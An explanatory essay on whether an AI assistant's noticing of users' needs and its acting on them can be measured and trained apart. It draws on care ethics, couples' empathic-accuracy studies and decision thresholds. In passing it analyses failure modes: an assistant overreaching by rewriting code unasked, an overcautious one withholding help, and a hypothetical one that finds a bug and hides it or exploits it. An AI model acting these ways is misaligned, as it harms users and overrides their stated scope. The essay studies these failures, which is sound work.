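# Noticing a need and acting well on it: can an AI assistant's attentiveness and responsiveness be measured and trained separately?

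## What it means to notice a need and to act well on it

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as editing files or booking travel. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. People seldom tell an assistant everything it needs to know to help them well, so much of its usefulness depends on how it handles what they leave out.

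Attentiveness is forming a correct belief about what a person needs, including needs they have not stated. A "belief" here is information the system holds that can guide what it writes, and "noticing" means coming to hold it. The word "belief" implies nothing about consciousness. Responsiveness is acting well on that belief, which can mean helping, asking, mentioning something or leaving it alone. The political theorist Joan Tronto, writing about care between people, used "responsiveness" differently, for how the person cared for reacts to the care.

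An assistant can fail a person by neglect or by overreach. Neglect is failing to act on a real need, whether the assistant missed it or ignored it. Overreach is acting on a need that does not exist, or doing more about a real one than the person wants or has allowed. Attentiveness can also fail in two ways, by missing real needs or by over-inference, which means attributing to a user traits or needs that the evidence does not support. An assistant that suspected a hidden worry behind every message would catch all the real worries but be wrong most of the time.

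### What counts as a need

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an assistant to fix a bug that crashes the checkout page when the basket is empty. Her stated request is the fix, and her underlying goal is a checkout that works and charges customers the right amount. She also has standards she wouldn't think to write down, such as getting the file back in the same programming language. If she adds that she has been up since four trying to fix the bug, her message also contains information about her wellbeing, which she may or may not want the assistant to address.

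The evidence for these needs varies in strength. She states the request, and her goal follows from it almost certainly. The remark about four in the morning is weaker evidence, since she may be exhausted and miserable or may simply work early. To judge whether the assistant's belief is right, a tester has to establish separately what she needed, and that gets harder the less directly the need follows from the request.

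### One request, two bugs

The shop owner's file has a second bug that she hasn't mentioned. If a customer reloads the page, the code applies the discount voucher twice. In every case, the assistant fixes the crash correctly, so only its handling of the voucher code differs. The last row of the table covers a variant where the voucher code works correctly.

| What the assistant believes | What it does beyond the requested fix | Noticing | Acting | Result |
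|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the second bug | Nothing | Fails | Has nothing to act on | Neglect |
| Sees the second bug | Nothing | Succeeds | Fails | Neglect |
| Sees the second bug | Points it out and leaves the code alone | Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither fault |
| Sees the second bug | Rewrites the voucher code unasked | Succeeds | Fails | Overreach |
| Sees a bug that does not exist | Rewrites working code | Fails | Fails | Overreach |

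An assistant that misses the voucher bug and one that sees it but doesn't mention it can send the owner identical replies, so nobody can tell from the reply whether the assistant noticed the bug. Conversely, an assistant that ends every answer with "there may be other problems in this file" will seem to have noticed something when it hasn't.

The table lists rewriting the voucher code as a failure of action, but it could also come from a mistaken belief. The assistant may have identified the bug correctly but wrongly concluded that the owner wanted everything in the file repaired. How much help she wants is also something to notice. On that reading, much overreach is a failure of attentiveness, and the line between failures of attentiveness and failures of action depends on which beliefs a tester checks.

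The right action also depends on what she has allowed. If she had written "fix anything you find", repairing the voucher code would be part of the job, and just mentioning the bug would not be enough. If she had written that a colleague was already working on vouchers, it might be best to say nothing. When the assistant is unsure that the bug is real, the right action also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the assistant asks a short question and the code turns out to be sound, she loses a moment of her time, so asking is sensible even when the assistant's belief is false.

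### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model. It lists five things about a person that Claude should attend to, including their immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata. Immediate desires are what the person wants from this exchange, read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content changed. Final goals are the motives behind the request. Someone who reports one bug presumably wants the whole program to run, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any others it comes across. Background desiderata are standards the user might not mention even when describing their goals, such as keeping to the same programming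 language.

The list also includes wellbeing, with the example of a user who says their boss will fire them unless the code gets fixed. Claude might "notice this stress and consider whether to address it". As with the second bug, Claude first notices something and then decides whether to act on it.

Autonomy, the fifth, limits what Claude may do about the other four. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it the user's way. However, Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and they consider the risk of excessive caution as real as the risk of harm.

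OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revises often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and a larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. The October 2025 version, now superseded, told the model to look past a user's literal wording to the intent behind it, but strictly limited its actions (OpenAI, 2025). If a user was having trouble with a peer, the model could suggest ways to handle it but must never message the peer on its own initiative. It also had to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, even if going beyond it seemed better for the user. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the model was to tell the user and ask. Under these rules, the model would point out the voucher bug to the shop owner and wait for a reply.

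The current Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions do not cover every situation. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

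Those two values can conflict when an assistant thinks it knows better than the person. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI addresses this. A model that follows instructions only literally, or that aims at immediate approval, fails people in cases they did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond if they learned facts they lack or had a chance to think. For example, the model can point out that a person about to send an angry email might later regret it. But it may not act on its forecast of the user's decision as though the user had already decided. Making the forecast is a matter of attentiveness, and under this rule even a correct forecast does not give the model permission to act.

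Mowshowitz reports that the revision also lets users widen the assistant's remit, because they can now explicitly override OpenAI's rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. New guidance on context in effect warns against over-inference, telling the model to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. By that standard, a voucher bug is an easy case when the shop's owner is at her desk. A bug that loses the shop money every minute while she is asleep would test the same rules much harder.

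Both companies present these texts as aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect their text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes for behaviour up to three months ahead and that its production models do not yet fully match the text. It adds that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what they will do with the answer. Even a very good model will therefore miss some unstated needs.

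### How an assistant learns to respond

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. In the process it learns grammar, facts and programming, and also a good deal about people, because predicting what someone on a help forum will write next is easier with some grasp of what that person wants. A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant, so developers train it further on example conversations and feedback.

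Feedback needs a scorer. People, or another AI system, compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give any reply a number. In a common design, the predicted chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

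Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, a program can supply the score instead, for example by running tests on code the assistant has written.

A developer's written aims can enter training at several points. Anthropic reports that Claude uses the constitution Anthropic wrote for it to produce practice conversations, responses that reflect the document's values, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions.

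In the basic method, the feedback applies directly only to the reply, not to the belief behind it. Suppose the judges prefer the reply that mentions the voucher bug. Training will make such mentions more common, but the assistant might get better at finding bugs, become readier to report the ones it already finds, or just learn to add a vague warning to everything. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons its developers did not intend, and then behave differently in new situations.

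An assistant's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed and believes into a reply or action. A policy can be learned, as when reinforcement learning shapes it, or written, such as "mention other bugs but do not fix them unasked". The assistant's user model is its beliefs about the person's goals, knowledge, state of mind and preferences. Some products store part of this model as notes that the user can read. The rest, if it exists at all, consists of patterns in the network's internal activity, and researchers have to infer it.

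Much of the testing relies on simulated users, which are language models that a tester has instructed to play a person, often with a goal and some facts to hold back at first. The tester knows the user's need because they wrote it, and they can rerun the conversation with one detail changed. But simulated users can be unrealistic. A simulated shop owner, for example, may reveal the hidden fact too readily or describe her mood more plainly than a tired person at a keyboard would.

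### Three tests

Whether attentiveness and responsiveness are separate properties, in any sense useful to someone building or judging an assistant, comes down to three tests.

To score noticing and acting separately, a tester needs one measure of what the assistant believed and another of what it did, and either must be able to come out badly while the other comes out well. With the shop owner's file, a tester could ask the assistant to list every bug, then start a fresh conversation and ask only for the crash to be fixed. An assistant that lists the voucher bug in the first conversation but doesn't mention it in the second seems to notice the bug and keep quiet about it. This evidence is imperfect, because asking for a list prompts the assistant to look for bugs, and it may never have looked for them while fixing the crash.

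Attentiveness and responsiveness could be measured separately and still vary together, just as height and weight have separate scales but tend to rise together. Comparing assistants that match on one property and differ on the other helps show whether the two vary independently. For example, two assistants might find equally many additional bugs, but one reports them and the other rewrites the file. A strong correlation between the properties may only mean that more capable models do better on every test, and a weak one may mean that one of the tests is mostly noise.

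To find out whether noticing and acting can be trained separately, somebody has to train one and check whether the other changes. Comparing finished assistants cannot settle this. A developer might train an assistant to find more bugs and check whether it also rewrites more code unasked, or train it to stop rewriting code unasked and check whether it still finds as many bugs. Separate training could work in one direction but not the other. Developers do not always distinguish the two in their own aims. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an update to its GPT-5 Instant model, trained to better "detect and respond to" possible signs of distress, without a separate account of each. There is also some reason to expect that training one will affect the other. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is.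 They worry that a rule always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person, could teach Claude that it cares more about covering itself than about the needs of the person it is talking to. They describe this as a risk and report no measurement of it, but if they are right, training an assistant to give one cautious response could also change what it notices.

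## Whether understanding a person already includes caring for them

A tester who asks an assistant to list every bug in the shop owner's file, and then scores the list, treats noticing as a neutral skill. An assistant that wanted to help her would score the same as one that planned to use the voucher bug to rob her. Several philosophers would object that this isn't the kind of noticing that matters, because they think understanding what a person needs means already being moved by it, or at least having made some moral effort on that person's behalf.

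The choice between these views affects how a tester describes a failure. Suppose an assistant can name the voucher bug when asked but leaves it out of its reply. If noticing is a neutral skill, the assistant noticed the need and neglected it. If noticing includes caring, the assistant never fully noticed the need, because it can't properly grasp a need that it gives no weight. If the second view is only a definition, no experiment could find an assistant that notices well and doesn't care. But the view can also be a claim about how attention works, that people who look at someone out of concern see things that others miss, and evidence can bear on that claim.

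### Care as one process

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and dependence rather than universal rules. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) sets out four phases of care that she developed with Berenice Fisher: recognising a need, taking responsibility for meeting it, doing the work, and finding out how well the work met the need. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists the four qualities she matches to these phases as attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. To Tronto, responsiveness means considering the position of the people receiving care as they see it, and staying alert to possible abuse.

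Tronto holds that care comes closer to the ideal when these phases fit together. One of her reasons is the danger of paternalism, in which carers assume they know what people need better than those people do. Another is that needs are open to dispute, and she argues that any agency that presumes they are fixed is likely to be mistaken and to do harm in trying to meet them. Noticing therefore continues after action begins, because the person's reaction to help is evidence about the need. For example, an assistant that mentions the voucher bug may learn only from the owner's answer that a colleague is already fixing it.

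This is a good argument against letting the tester alone decide what the user needed and against judging an assistant on a single reply, but a weaker one against keeping two scores. Tronto describes how the parts of good care fit together, but much of her work is about care in which they fail to. She coined "privileged irresponsibility" to describe how well-off people buy care, delegate the work and avoid responsibility for its quality. Such people know the need exists and have paid someone to meet it. Her phases are useful for diagnosis because each can fail while another succeeds.

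Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, a director of research at Oxford, have applied Tronto's phases of care to AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents their six principles, the first four of which are Tronto's. The project's website, Civic AI, restates each principle as something an institution can inspect.

| Phase of care | Quality | Question in the 6-Pack |
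|---|---|---|
| Recognising a need | Attentiveness | What do the people closest to the problem see that institutions miss? |
| Taking responsibility | Responsibility | Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail? |
| Doing the work | Competence | Does the system work in practice, and is it safe when it fails? |
| Receiving care | Responsiveness | Can the people affected contest the outcome and force a repair? |

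The four form a loop, in which complaints and repairs affect what the system attends to next. Tang and Green add solidarity, which concerns cooperation between organisations, and symbiosis, which requires each system to stay local, limited and easy to shut down.

*Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, 2026) treats attentiveness mostly as a property of institutions. It describes a care worker who ends a twelve-hour night shift with an hour of paperwork that a new AI transcription tool was supposed to handle. The tool's makers had designed it to solve an administrative problem and had not asked her or the residents what they needed. A test of how well the tool's model reads a user's message would not detect that failure, because it happened before anyone typed a message.

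The 6-Pack also shows that someone can treat care as one process and still measure its parts, since it assigns a separate headline measure to each principle. The project's website advertises a podcast that describes compassion as a way of being, not a skill to train into a system. If that is right, a developer could raise every score without producing a compassionate assistant, though the scores could still be measuring something.

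### Attention as moral work

Nel Noddings, one of the founders of care ethics, makes a stronger claim about attention itself. In her 1984 book *Caring*, she called the carer's attention "engrossment", meaning that the carer takes in the other person on that person's own terms, without projecting herself onto them. Some readers took the word to mean infatuation, so she replaced it with "attention". Noddings (2010), in *Complexity in Caring and Empathy*, regrets that something was lost in the change. The attention she means is open to what the other person feels. Unlike a student's attention before a test, it does not serve a goal the listener already had. Noddings, in *Caring in education*, adds that it is "not merely diagnostic", because it does not measure the person against an ideal fixed in advance. By that standard, an assistant that checked each message against a list of common user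 needs would be diagnosing the user.

In her usual sequence, the carer listens, begins to feel something close to what the other person feels, and then undergoes "motivational displacement", in which the carer puts her own projects aside for a while and directs her energy to the other person's needs. But when somebody is badly hurt in front of us, the feeling comes first and draws our attention.

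Noddings acknowledges that the sequence can break down. A listener may be alarmed or disgusted by what she hears, and may have to explain why a need cannot or should not be satisfied. Noddings also describes looking at a pile of charity appeals. She feels for the victims and does not look away, but she concludes that she cannot respond to them all and that attempting motivational displacement is "hopeless". Her own account therefore includes a case in which someone understands and feels for others but does nothing further, perhaps rightly.

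These cases do not refute her claim about the start of the sequence. She argues that people who think they already know someone's mind analyse his words from their own point of view and find their opinion confirmed. They believe they have understood him, but they had in effect made up their minds before he spoke. If she is right, a listener's attitude affects their accuracy, so a tester cannot treat accuracy as a skill that works equally well whatever the listener's motive.

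Iris Murdoch, the British philosopher and novelist who influenced Noddings, thought much of morality lies in how people see one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, she thought that egoism and fantasy keep us from recognising that others are as real as we are, and that we overcome them slowly and never completely. She also held that recognising this reality motivates us to act morally. Sometimes the way we see a situation makes what to do so obvious that we act without deliberating.

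Murdoch's best-known example is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married a common and tiresome girl. M suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, decides to look again, and gradually comes to see the young woman differently. Murdoch stipulates that M behaves beautifully throughout, so only her view of the young woman changes. She meant to show that M has done moral work even though nobody could observe it. But because M's conduct stays the same while her perception changes, a tester who scored only her conduct would also give her full marks both before and after.

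Noddings takes the lesson to be that we should see the other person in the best possible light, which is a different aim from seeing them accurately. If the daughter-in-law really were spiteful, the kindest view of her would be false, and an assistant that always read its users generously would sometimes fail to notice that a person needed to hear an unwelcome fact. Murdoch's own standard seems closer to accuracy. *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* describes goodness, in her view, as the ability to see people undistorted by how we fear, expect or would like them to be. Wanting to think well of someone can also distort how we see them.

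The philosopher Lawrence Blum draws a more practical conclusion from Murdoch. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), he argues that a person can have excellent principles and reason skilfully from them, but that both may be useless if she doesn't perceive that a situation calls for them. He thinks one of the most important moral differences between people is whether they see the moral features of a situation. Two assistants might both follow a rule to acknowledge distress, while only one takes the shop owner's remark about being up since four as a possible sign of it. Blum gives perception more weight than most moral theories had. His argument also implies that perception can vary while principles and reasoning stay the same, which is necessary for a tester to score noticing separately.

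### Knowing what someone wants and not caring

Researchers in AI safety have usually assumed that understanding a person does not include caring for them. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. Because the definition is about motive, an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to realise that its operator would mind a side effect. Christiano counts those as failures of knowledge or ability. Under this definition, learning more about the operator would make the assistant better at its job but no more aligned.

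By this definition, an assistant that misses the voucher bug may be perfectly aligned, but one that finds the bug and hides it probably is not. The distinction between aligned and misaligned does not exactly match the one between noticing and acting well, because an assistant could know what the owner needs, try hard to provide it and still make a mess of her file. Acting well takes both motive and skill, so we cannot tell from a bad action score alone which was missing.

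In *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), Rob Bensinger argues that what people mean is a factual question, and that a machine will act on the answer only if its goals already direct it to. He was responding to some people's suggestion that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to work out what its makers really meant, and so would do it. Bensinger's answer is that greater intelligence would improve the machine's knowledge of our wishes but leave it free to pursue something else. His argument shows that a system could know what people want without caring about it, but not how often training produces such a system. Researchers have since found language models that represent a user's intent without acting on it.

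Inverse reinforcement learning, an older training method, separates inferring a person's goal from adopting it. As Christian (2025) explains in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, a system watches what a person does, infers the goal that would explain the behaviour, and then adopts that goal as its own. Engineers at Stanford used the method to train a model helicopter to fly stunts from demonstrations by human pilots. A system can infer the goal correctly and still adopt it in the wrong way. For example, a household robot that sees someone reach for a cup of coffee should bring that person the coffee, not start wanting coffee for itself. Christian also points out that adopting a person's goal correctly does not amount to caring for them, because carers often have to refuse what someone asks for, especially with children.

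Christian also cites the psychologist Felix Warneken, who showed that eighteen-month-olds who see an adult struggling to open a door with full hands will go and help without being asked. They do this years before they can pass a standard test of understanding other people's beliefs. Recognising a goal and wanting to help with it appear together, at least in early childhood, which helps explain why understanding a person and caring for them feel like one thing.

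### Measuring how well people read each other

Psychologists have a way to test whether understanding a person and caring for them can occur separately in adults. William Ickes and colleagues developed it around 1990 and called what it measures "empathic accuracy". *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People’s Minds...* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and describes the procedure. A camera records a person in conversation. The person then watches the recording, which stops at set points, and reports what they were thinking or feeling at each one. Someone else, often the other party to the conversation, watches the same recording and guesses what the person was thinking or feeling at those points. Independent judges compare each guess with the report.

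On a common scale, a guess earns 0 points if its content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same:

accuracy = 100 × points earned / points available

Ten stops give a maximum of 20 points, so a listener who earns four scores 20%. Long-term partners score about the same. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) reports averages of 19% to 22% for how accurately partners in 155 couples inferred the thoughts and feelings the other had during an argument. Calling a partner "accurate" in these studies therefore means only that they miss somewhat less than other partners do.

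In a rival method, the listener turns a dial to track how positive or negative the speaker feels from moment to moment. When one researcher used both methods, the scores did not correlate. Accuracy in the Ickes procedure depends more on what the speaker says than on facial expression or posture, so the procedure is a closer model for a text-based assistant than a test of reading faces would be.

### What concern adds to accuracy

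*Is Empathic Accuracy Enough to Facilitate Responsive Behavior in Dyadic Interaction?* (Winczewski et al., 2016) reports the most direct test in people of the split between understanding and caring. The researchers asked 91 couples to discuss something that was causing one partner stress, then assessed how accurately the listener read the speaker, how much concern the listener felt and how responsively the listener behaved. Accuracy went with more responsive behaviour when concern was high, but when concern was low, accuracy did not help and may have done harm.

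This suggests that understanding and concern work only in combination. However, the researchers measured concern rather than manipulating it, so another factor, such as concerned listeners having happier relationships, could explain the pattern. The outcome measure may also favour concerned listeners. Psychologists in this field use "responsiveness" for behaviour that makes the other person feel understood, validated and cared for, and a listener who feels no concern will struggle to make someone feel cared for, however useful the advice. By contrast, the shop owner can get a good bug report from an assistant that conveys no warmth.

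Verhofstadt, Devoldre and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions*, found a smaller role for concern. They recorded couples in two ten-minute conversations. Each partner took a turn describing a personal problem that the other had not caused. The recording stopped after every minute so that both could report their own thoughts, guess their partner's thoughts and rate how sorry they had felt for their partner. Observers classified each thing the helper said. Forty-five couples completed the study.

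More accurate helpers gave more practical support, such as specific advice or an offer to do something. Practical support made up an average of 16% of a helper's turns, and this share was about 2.6 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. Concern did not predict more practical support or more comfort and encouragement, whether it was measured by ratings from the conversation or by a questionnaire about the helper's general character. But helpers whose questionnaires showed more concern criticised, belittled the problem or gave useless advice less often, by about 3.5 points from an average of 9%.

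These results do not contradict those of Winczewski and colleagues, because Verhofstadt and colleagues tested whether concern predicts support by itself, not whether it changes the effect of accuracy. They also suggest that both partners felt so much pressure to be supportive in the laboratory that differences in concern hardly affected their behavior. The study estimated about eighty coefficients from 45 couples, so a single result such as the one for practical support (p = .03) would be weak evidence without earlier studies that found the same.

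A less prominent result bears on Noddings's claim that people see more when they attend to someone with concern. The concern that helpers felt during the conversation had almost no correlation with how accurately they read their spouses (.00 for men and .02 for women). However, the sample is too small to rule out a correlation of up to about .3, and feeling sorry for someone is not the receptive attention that Noddings describes. Helpers who described themselves as good at taking other people's perspectives were not noticeably more accurate either, which is a reason not to rely on an assistant's account of its own attentiveness.

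People can also use an accurate understanding of a partner for their own ends. In an earlier study, Hinnekens and other colleagues found that some kinds of demanding behaviour in arguments were associated with greater accuracy about the partner. Their explanation is that people who want to change a partner have a reason to learn which "buttons to push". The data from the 155 couples include observers' ratings of blame and of pressure for change. The published report gives only averages for these ratings and does not test the link, but other researchers can use the data to do so.

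### Which depends on which

Hodges and colleagues asked why so many people assume that those who read others well are also kind to them. They collected 79 papers that used versions of the Ickes method and found 14 that compared accuracy with some benefit to another person, very broadly defined. In 13 of these, greater accuracy went with more kindness or support, or with less aggression. But the link often held only under some condition, for example for men and not for women, so this is weaker evidence that understanding brings care than the count suggests.

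The choice of participants also matters. Of the 79 papers, 24 studied romantic couples and another six studied carers or counsellors, whose job is to look after the person they are trying to understand. If nearly everyone in a study already cares, accuracy will appear helpful by itself, as the results of Winczewski and colleagues would also lead one to expect. Hodges and colleagues note that con artists, sexual abusers grooming a victim and negotiators looking for a weakness can use accuracy against someone. They acknowledge that such uses have hardly been studied, partly because setting them up would be unethical.

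In their own explanation, motive affects accuracy. People work at reading someone when it matters to them, much as they memorise a telephone number only when they expect to need it. A kind motive can direct attention to another person's thoughts and so improve accuracy, but paying attention does not necessarily make anyone kinder. Other motives direct attention too. People read those they find attractive more accurately, and anxious partners are more accurate when they feel the relationship is under threat. A motive can also reduce accuracy, as when people read a partner less well while the partner is judging how attractive other people are. Tronto, writing within care ethics, holds a compatible view. In *Care ethics in theory and practice* (Parra Jounou and Tronto, 2024), she says that nobody is simply uncaring, though some people care for the wrong things, such as money or their own ego.

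People can therefore have the ability to understand someone without the motive to help them. What they want affects where they look, and so what they notice, as well as what they do with what they find. There is much less evidence that understanding someone leads people to want to help them. Murdoch and Noddings are right that motive affects noticing, but the motive need not be concern for the person.

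Acting well on a person's need depends only partly on reading them accurately. Hodges and colleagues observe that people often give competent help without inferring anything subtle, because they can ask. They also question how kind it is to pursue thoughts that someone has chosen to keep private, so noticing more is not always better. They found few methods that make people more accurate at the Ickes task, though telling people how well they did may help.

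## When belief and action can be separated in theory

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, noticing can be separated from acting in a precise sense. The assistant can't observe the person's need, so it has to work from evidence. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the chosen action.

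The shop owner might have a hidden need for sympathy after a bad night. The evidence is what she has written, and the belief is the probability the assistant assigns to her having that need. The assistant can say something kind, ask how she is or just fix the bug, and how bad each choice would be depends on whether the need is real.

The belief changes by Bayes' rule. For each possible need, written θ, the assistant multiplies its old belief by how likely the new evidence would be if that need were real, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

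new belief in θ ∝ P(evidence | θ) × old belief in θ

Suppose that 10% of people who report a bug would welcome sympathy, and that 30% of those people mention a sleepless night, compared with 5% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, 30 people who want sympathy and 45 who don't would mention a sleepless night. An assistant that reads such a remark should therefore estimate a 40% probability (30 in 75) that the person wants sympathy.

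To choose an action *a*, the assistant adds up its cost under each possible need, weighted by the belief *b* in that need:

expected cost of *a* = Σ *b*(θ) × cost(*a*, θ)

The formula doesn't include the conversation, so a different remark that also led to 40% would call for the same reply. This still holds when the assistant plans several messages ahead, because what the person writes next depends on her need, the present situation and what the assistant does, so the assistant can predict that from its belief too. An ideal decision-maker could throw away the transcript if it kept its belief and the current state of the task. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

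But the belief has to cover everything that affects how good or bad each action would be, including whether the voucher bug exists and how much help the owner wants.

### The threshold for helping

In the simplest version, a need is either present or absent and the assistant either helps or doesn't. Let *p* be the probability of the need, *c* the cost of needless help and *m* the cost of a missed need. Helping costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and holding back costs *pm*. Helping is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* < *pm*, which rearranges to:

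*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If a missed need is nine times as bad as needless help, the assistant should help whenever the probability of a need is above 10%. Just above that threshold, nearly nine in ten of its offers will be needless. Even a good policy will therefore produce some needless offers, so a tester can't fault it just by counting them.

Researchers at Microsoft built this kind of reasoning into software assistants in the 1990s. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel. The prototype watched for signs of trouble, such as a pause after a burst of activity, a search through several menus or an undone command, and estimated how likely the user was to have each of about 40 problems. It separately estimated the probability that the user would want help at that moment, and offered help unasked only when this probability passed a threshold.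 Users could move the threshold with a "volume control", which changed how readily help appeared without changing the estimates.

In 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, which many people remember as an animated paperclip. The product kept a simpler form of the inference about users' needs but left out the automatic decision to offer help based on it, so users saw the results only when they asked for assistance. At least in software, then, inferring a need could be separated from deciding to offer help.

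*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the threshold in general form, using the value to the user of help and of no help, both when the need is present and when it is absent. Here, *c* is how much worse off unwanted help leaves the user than no help, and *m* is how much better off wanted help leaves them. The paper's example is LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and a separate rule compared that probability with the thresholds.

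In Horvitz's model, the harm from each kind of mistake also depends on the situation. The threshold for helping rises when someone is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help is worse then, and falls when someone is in a hurry, because missed help is worse. The right action can therefore change while the belief stays the same.

### One hundred conversations

Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations contain a need, and a detector flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. If missing a need is 9 times as bad as helping needlessly, the assistant should help when the probability of a need is above 10%. That probability is 8 in 17, or 47%, for a flagged conversation and 2 in 83, or 2.4%, for an unflagged one. The assistant should therefore help in every flagged conversation and hold back in the rest.

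An assistant that acts on every flag helps needlessly 9 times and misses 2 needs, for a total penalty of 9 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 27 points. No other rule based on these flags has a lower penalty. An assistant with perfect knowledge would have no penalty, so all 27 points are due to errors in noticing. Acting on every flag can serve as a reference policy for other assistants with the same detector, because any penalty above 27 is due to how they act.

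| Assistant | Needless help | Missed needs | Total cost | Due to noticing | Due to acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every flag | 9 | 2 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Timid: acts on 4 true and 4 false flags | 4 | 6 | 58 | 27 | 31 |
| Always intervenes | 90 | 0 | 90 | 27 | 63 |

The assistant that always intervenes meets all ten needs. It would score as the most attentive of the three on a test that counted only unmet needs, even though it ignores its detector.

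How the total penalty divides depends on the penalty for a missed need. If that were 1 instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 50% and no flag would justify acting. Acting on every flag would bring a total penalty of 11. Never helping and the timid assistant's policy would each bring 10, the lowest total possible with this detector. The assistant's timidity, which accounts for more than half its total penalty in the table, would no longer be a fault.

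The division also depends on what the timid assistant believed. It ignored nine flags, four of them correct. If it gave each of those only a 5% chance of being right, it followed the rule faithfully from a mistaken belief, and the extra 31 points count as a failure of noticing. To tell the difference, a tester needs the assistant's probabilities as well as its flags. The flags also depend on how much evidence somebody decided should trigger one, and a poor choice would have added to the 27 points. There may also be some of those 27 points that no detector could have avoided, if the two people it missed gave no hint of what they needed.

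### When asking is an option

Horvitz considers asking as a third option besides acting and waiting. A question is usually less bothersome than unwanted help, but slightly less useful than immediate help when the person needs it. This creates two thresholds for the probability that the person needs help. The assistant waits below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. Mutlu still teaches these options as "Act, Ask, or Wait" in a 2026 university lecture.

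Suppose that in the hundred conversations, asking a question loses a quarter of a point and the answer always reveals whether there is a need. With the original penalties, asking is best whenever the probability of a need is between 2.8% and 75%. The assistant should now ask in each of the 17 flagged conversations and do nothing in the other 83. The questions lose 4.25 points and the two missed needs lose 18. The detector hasn't changed, but the points lost due to noticing have fallen from 27 to 22.25. Acting on every flag, which was the best policy before, now loses 4.75 more points than asking.

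The detector is also worth much less when the assistant can ask questions. Without questions, the best an assistant with no detector can do is help everyone or help no one, and it loses 90 points either way, so the detector saves 63 points. If it can ask questions, an assistant with no detector can ask everyone and lose only 25 points, so the detector saves just 2.75. In practice, people would tire of being asked in every conversation and each question would lose more points, but the value of noticing a need would still depend on what else the assistant could do.

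Some kinds of help require almost no belief about the person's goal. *AvE* (2020) proposes training assistants to increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, which is useful whatever the goal is. An assistant that saves a copy of the shop owner's file before changing anything helps her in the same way. A tester who scored only how well the assistant guessed her intentions would miss this help.

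Asking is a way of noticing, because what the assistant believes next depends on which question it asked. Two assistants might read messages equally well, but after five exchanges the one that asks questions will know more than the one that doesn't. If a tester scores only the assistants' final beliefs, reluctance to ask will look like poor attention.

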